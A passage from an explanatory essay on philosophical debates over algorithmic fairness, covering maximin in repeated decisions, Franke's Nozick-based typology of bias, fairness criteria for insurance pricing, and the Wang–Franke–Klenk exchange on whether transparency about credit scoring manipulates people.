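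The example relies on a strict reading of the principle. As Tungodden and Vallentyne note, people generally interpret it as leximin, a rule that compares the worst off first and, if they are equally well off, moves on to the next worst off. Leximin would select the unequal awards here, because they harm nobody. But the objection returns if the equal award is 3 instead of 2. Every version of maximin then selects the equal award in both rounds, and the students end up with 6 each, which is worse for both than 8 and 7.

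Much depends on whether the same person loses each time. If the unequal award had given Dana 2 and Eli 5 in both rounds, she would have ended with 4, and the equal awards would have been better for her. Repeated losses matter in a similar way when outcomes are random. In a lottery from the same post, a person gets 1 with a probability of 20%, 2 with 60% and 5 with 20%. Suppose each decision is such a lottery, while a cautious alternative always gives 1.5. Over ten independent decisions, the lottery gives 24 on average, and the chance of getting less than the cautious 15 is only about one in 500. But if each person gets the same result every time, one in five ends up with only 10.

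So the objection is strongest when different decisions go against different people. People whom a credit model rates poorly may also find it harder to get a job or a flat, and for them, applying maximin to each decision could still raise the minimum. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents* offers some evidence for this from simulated harvesting, where software agents that used maximin in their own decisions produced societies with a higher minimum than the comparison agents did. This is compatible with Franke's argument, since he denies only that using maximin in each decision guarantees a higher minimum overall.

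*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a reply published in the same journal later that year, accepts that applying the principle locally isn't enough to make society fair, and moves the discussion to politics. Taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more to reduce inequality than adjusting algorithms. The reply also criticises the limits of Rawlsian political philosophy and calls for collective action.

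Such policies could well do more for the poor than a fairer credit model. But they don't help the bank's programmer much, who can't introduce a basic income and still has to choose a model. Money also wouldn't make up for every unfair decision. Someone who stays in prison because of a wrong prediction needs a better prediction, or a court that doesn't rely on predictions.

### Would a very large system escape the objection?

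Rawls called the difference principle a macro principle, not a micro one, because he meant it for the basic structure of society, the major institutions that together shape people's prospects in life. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, starts from this restriction when it considers whether fairness and algorithms are incompatible.

The restriction also suggests a defence. The forum post imagines a national system that sets everyone's taxes, pays out benefits and adjusts health insurance premiums. Such a system is arguably part of the basic structure, so Rawls's principle would apply to it directly.

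That would depend partly on what belongs to the basic structure, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a disagreement about this. Some philosophers include only institutions with legal power to coerce, which would cover a tax authority's system but not a private bank's credit model. Others decide by how profoundly an institution affects people, which might bring in a dominant credit model.

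But belonging to the basic structure isn't enough, because Rawls wanted to judge its institutions as one scheme. A tax system can interact with schools, housing and the labour market just as one scholarship round interacts with another, and the arithmetic would be the same if the two rounds were two ministries.

Even knowing what the first ministry has done doesn't help the second much. Once the first has given Dana and Eli 3 each, the second can bring them to 9 and 5 with its unequal option or to 6 and 6 with its equal one. Maximin requires 6 and 6. To reach 8 and 7, the two ministries have to plan together from the start. The defence therefore succeeds for a system that controls everything relevant to people's prospects, or for institutions that coordinate as if they were one. A large system that ignores the others has the same problem as a small one and affects more people.

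## What does he say about bias and transparency in automated decisions?

Franke's 2022 article on bias distinguishes between applying a rule unevenly and choosing it for a bad reason. A bank could do either, even if its rule for granting loans is fair. Franke takes the distinction from *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) by the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He also draws the main ideas of two later commentaries from two of Nozick's other books.

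### Two levels of bias

Nozick calls it first-level bias when people apply existing standards unevenly, and second-level bias when they choose standards because these will work against a particular group. He mentions only in a note that the choice of standards can also be merely arbitrary. Franke develops this remark and extends it to the application of standards. He calls bias "discrimination" if somebody intends it to exclude certain cases, and "arbitrariness" otherwise.

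This gives four types, which a bank that asks loan applicants for a payslip can illustrate:

| | Discrimination | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| First level: uneven application | A clerk demands a payslip only from members of group Y, to keep them out. | Everyone has to send a payslip, but the bank's software often misreads the kind that members of group Y have. |
| Second level: biased choice of standard | The bank demands a payslip from everyone because it knows that few members of group Y have one. | The bank demands a payslip from everyone because its old system did, and nobody thought of accepting tax returns. |

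Franke doesn't use "discriminating" and "arbitrary" as moral judgments. A bank that sets its standards to exclude people who can't repay is discriminating in his sense, and he thinks any prudent banker has to do this. A clerk who kindly waives the payslip requirement for one applicant is being arbitrary. Most legal systems also define discrimination differently, without requiring intent.

Franke's medical example is the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. A hospital may use the same device and the same threshold for everyone, yet it overestimates the oxygen level of Black patients more often than that of white patients. If staff use the readings to decide who needs help first, some Black patients may wait with dangerously low oxygen. Franke supposes that the designers mostly tested the device on people like themselves. He calls the bias arbitrary, even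 though it consistently disadvantages the same group, because a different team might just as unintentionally have built a device that failed other patients.

The classification becomes harder once people know about the fault. A hospital that keeps using the uncorrected readings doesn't want to harm anyone, but it knows the readings are faulty. Franke discusses such foreseen side effects without fully settling how to classify them. If discrimination requires an aim to exclude people, a manufacturer that ignores warnings for years falls into the same category as one that never received any. That seems too coarse for assigning blame, though Franke presents the typology as a contribution to the study of rationality, not ethics.

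### The Berkeley admissions

Nozick's own example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a much smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, but each department admitted men and women at about the same rate.

Both can be true, as in this hypothetical case. One department has 400 male and 100 female applicants and admits half of each group. Another has 100 male and 400 female applicants and admits a tenth of each group. Each department treats the sexes alike, but overall 210 of 500 men get in (42%) and only 90 of 500 women (18%).

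A statistician looking for uneven application would find none. Nozick asked why the departments that women preferred had so few places. Perhaps the university gave them less money because they attracted women, which would be second-level discrimination. He didn't claim that this had happened, only that the admission figures could not rule it out. To find out, somebody would have to investigate how the university allocated its money.

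### What an explanation can repair

Explanation techniques show which inputs led a system to its decision. If the bank learns from them that its software misreads some payslips, it will presumably want to fix the software. But the clerk who singles out group Y already knows what an explanation would show. Franke describes unintended uneven application as roughly a problem of beliefs, and the intended kind as a problem of desires. An explanation may still help against the clerk if it becomes public and causes an outcry, but that requires a whistle-blower or outside access to the system.

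The bank can often compare outcomes between groups it already has in mind. Explanations are more useful for finding a factor that nobody thought to check.

They do less about a badly chosen standard. Amazon, IBM, Google and Microsoft offer developers tools that test systems for bias, but these tools only check a system against standards that somebody has already chosen. Franke thinks arbitrary choices of standard are common, because developers use the data they happen to have, prefer large data sets to small ones and reuse old components. The buyer is also often not the user, so somebody who orders soap dispensers for a public toilet may never find out that they don't respond to dark skin.

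Franke may draw this line a little too sharply. A bank that writes "refused because there was no payslip" also reveals its standard, and a self-employed applicant will ask why a tax return won't do. She doesn't learn why the bank chose payslips, but she has something to object to.

Even a bank that examines its standards carefully cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, X and Y, apply for loans, and 80 from X but only 50 from Y would repay. In both groups, the bank accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. But 64 of the 68 people it accepts from X repay (94%), compared with 40 of the 50 from Y (80%). If the bank adjusts its decisions to make these shares equal, the error rates will differ.

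Franke concludes that some arbitrariness will always remain, but that people can reduce it bit by bit. They can state and examine their reasons for a standard, involve more varied people in the design, and ensure users can choose between competing products. The trials with the deck of cards were an attempt to involve more varied people. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he adds that removing every personal perspective from ethics would be a mistake even if it were possible.

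### Which standard suits an insurer?

In 2023, Baumann and Loi proposed a standard for private insurance. They compared three measures of fairness between groups:

- **Independence:** the groups pay the same premium on average.
- **Separation:** among people with the same actual claims, the groups pay the same premium on average.
- **Sufficiency:** among people who pay the same premium, the groups have the same claims on average.

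The bank above meets the yes-or-no version of separation but not the yes-or-no version of sufficiency. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) describe the general result that a predictive model cannot fully meet both criteria except in extraordinary circumstances.

Baumann and Loi assume that private insurance spreads the cost of bad luck but doesn't subsidise people who are poor or at high risk. Independence conflicts with this whenever groups differ in average risk. Suppose low-risk customers cost 100 a year and high-risk customers 400, and that group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member while group B has the reverse. Equalising the group averages while charging equal prices for equal risks requires charging all six people 250. The low-risk customers would then have good reason to leave, unless the state forced them to stay.

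Separation is a fairness test that compares people by what happened to them, such as whether they had an accident. But people buy insurance so that the cost of an accident doesn't depend on who turns out to have one. Even an insurer that knew everyone's risk perfectly would usually fail this test, because among drivers who had no accident this year, one group still includes more high-risk people than the other.

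Sufficiency is the remaining criterion, and Baumann and Loi also argue for it directly. If women and men each pay 3,000 kronor, but the women's claims average 2,000 and the men's 2,800, the women get less for the same money. An insurer can check for this difference in its records, but it can never observe an individual customer's true risk, only whether she had an accident.

Sufficiency is still a modest standard, because an insurer can meet it while overcharging careful people and undercharging careless ones, as long as the errors cancel out within each group. The law may also prevent insurers from meeting this standard. European insurers have not been allowed to set premiums by sex since 2012, so where women are the lower risk and no other information reveals this, they will tend to claim less than men who pay the same premium.

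### From insurance premiums to the minimal state

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency*, a commentary on an article by Baumann and Loi, Franke argues that reasoning like theirs about algorithmic fairness has an overlooked connection to Nozick's derivation of the minimal state in political philosophy.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick begins with people who have no state and pay private agencies to protect them. Essential Scholars (2023) explains that agencies that usually agree have reason to merge for efficiency. Agencies that fight either lose to a stronger rival or merge to avoid further fighting. Customers join voluntarily, so the mergers violate nobody's rights. Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a hostile critique, traces the remaining stages from the resulting dominant agency to an "ultraminimal" state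 and then a minimal one.

The ultraminimal state claims a monopoly on force but protects only paying customers. Nozick thinks it owes something to the people it forbids from using risky methods to enforce their own rights, and it becomes a minimal state by protecting them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, a minimal state only protects the rights to life, liberty, property and contract.

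A protective agency is much like an insurer. If it charges everyone 250, a rival can offer low-risk customers protection for 150 and leave the first agency with those who cost 400. An agency that must attract voluntary customers to grow therefore probably has to price by risk, and it can meet the fairness standard of sufficiency. The same pressure might instead produce several agencies that specialise in different risks, which would give critics another reason to doubt that one would come to dominate.

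Once the agency becomes a state, its customers can't leave as easily. It could charge everyone the same, but a follower of Nozick would see this as forcing some people to subsidise others. If it keeps pricing by risk, people in dangerous neighbourhoods pay the most to have their basic rights protected. That may be acceptable for car insurance, but it's much harder to defend for a state.

### Can accurate information manipulate people?

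Franke's other debate began with an article by Wang, *Transparency as Manipulation* (2022). Algorithmic transparency means showing what influences an automated system's output, and most writers consider it good. Wang drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's ideas about power to examine FICO, a credit score that over 90% of American lenders use.

Consumers can find out what kinds of data affect their credit score, including whether they pay their bills on time. Wang argues that they gradually come to see paying on time as a natural norm and the score as scientific, and stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders profit from these disciplined customers, so even accurate information can serve the interests of those who publish it.

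Franke replied the same year that the facts don't settle how anyone should feel about them. A person can accept that credit scoring reflects lenders' interests and could have been different, yet still think it's a good system. To help people decide, he borrowed the idea of an act in equilibrium from Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). An act is in equilibrium if the person would want to do it just as much after learning what caused her to want it.

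Suppose someone pays by credit card because she has read that some extra debt won't hurt her credit score. She then learns that such debt doesn't lower the score because lenders earn interest on it, and decides to pay cash. Her original intention was in disequilibrium, since she gave it up once she learned the reason for the rule. But she may also pay her card bill on time because late payments lower her score, learn that this rule protects lenders, and still want to pay on time because she values a working credit system. Franke argues, as a partial answer, that it is rational for individuals to worry about transparency to the extent that a lack of it leads them to act on intentions like the first. He also points out that nobody has time to examine the causes of everything they do.

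In *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?* (2023), Wang objected that this turns a political question into a personal one. Wang argues that democracy needs citizens who can reflect critically when they want to, so society has a duty to protect that ability even if many individuals don't care. Wang compares these individuals to supposedly happy slaves, whose happiness would not have made slavery just.

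The comparison assumes that credit scoring is unjust, which is part of what is in dispute. Franke also does not treat contentment as enough, since a contented person might change her mind after learning what made her content. But Wang's point about reflection shows a weakness in the equilibrium test. If a system has weakened people's ability to criticise it, they may approve of it even after learning how it shaped them.

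### Manipulation as indifference

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) agrees with Wang that transparency can manipulate people but disagrees about why. Wang relies on the idea that manipulators exploit vulnerabilities. Klenk replies that following norms is an ordinary human trait, and that a boss who openly threatens an employee exploits a vulnerability without manipulating anyone. If a credit system is unfair, the harm comes from the system, and keeping it secret would hardly help.

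Klenk himself holds that people manipulate others when they try to influence them but don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons. He gives the example of an organisation that explains its credit-rating algorithm to comply with the law and win users' trust. The explanation is manipulative if the organisation didn't design it to show users why the system deserves their trust.

Only the motive for choosing the means matters for this definition. If two banks published the same text, one to help customers understand and the other only to look trustworthy, only the second would be manipulating them. Klenk compares this to deception, where a deceiver may accidentally make somebody believe the truth. The view captures what is wrong with an explanation whose writer doesn't care whether it explains anything. It is less convincing for a notice written only to satisfy a regulator, an example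 Klenk also mentions, because the writer may not be trying to influence the customer.

Companies also have many employees with mixed motives. Klenk suggests that a company may have other aims, but the aim of revealing reasons has to make a real difference to the method it chooses. One could look for evidence of this by comparing the chosen method with clearer available ones. Klenk leaves open whose motives count.

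### Berlin's two concepts of liberty

Franke answered Klenk in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, which is the ability to live according to one's higher or more rational self. A gambler whom nobody stops from entering a casino has negative liberty, but he lacks positive liberty if he wishes he could stay away.

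Franke thinks that people who act on enough good information are free in the negative sense. The critics of transparency want more than this, and he thinks their concerns align with positive liberty. The link is most direct for Wang, who worries that people fail to act in their true interests. Franke also sees an indirect link for Klenk, since revealing reasons to people improves their ability to make decisions.

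Berlin's warning then applies. It is harder to know what another person's higher self wants than to see that someone has locked a door, and rulers can claim such knowledge to justify coercion. Franke considers positive liberty a worthy ideal, but fears that promoting it may be hard to reconcile with due process and the rule of law.

Klenk replied in 2024 that his view fits negative liberty better. The sentence "the output of the algorithm determines your credit rating" is accurate, but useless to someone who doesn't know what a credit rating is. Revealing reasons to her, he argues, means giving her good information, without deciding what her higher self should want. His definition also leaves open whether a given manipulation is wrong, so it doesn't by itself justify regulation. He adds that if vague ideals are dangerous because people can interpret them to suit themselves, the worry applies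 to most of AI ethics, which relies on values such as justice and autonomy.

Klenk seems right that helping someone understand a credit rating doesn't require a theory of her true self. But in 2023 he suggested that regulation should encourage robust motives to reveal reasons. An authority that enforced this would have to judge why a company wrote its explanation as it did, and Franke's concern about due process would then apply to the company's motives instead of the customer's higher self. A rule that only required explanations to pass a comprehension test with ordinary customers would avoid this problem, but it would not target manipulation as Klenk defines it.

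Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, raises a related difficulty about the algorithms that select social media posts and advertisements. Standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude, which is often impossible to identify in such cases, so Graff proposes to look at the risks to users' personal autonomy instead. This avoids having to identify motives, but it moves closer to positive liberty, where Franke urges the most caution. The difficulty is probably smaller for a bank's explanation of its credit ratings, because somebody at the bank had to write or at least approve the explanation.
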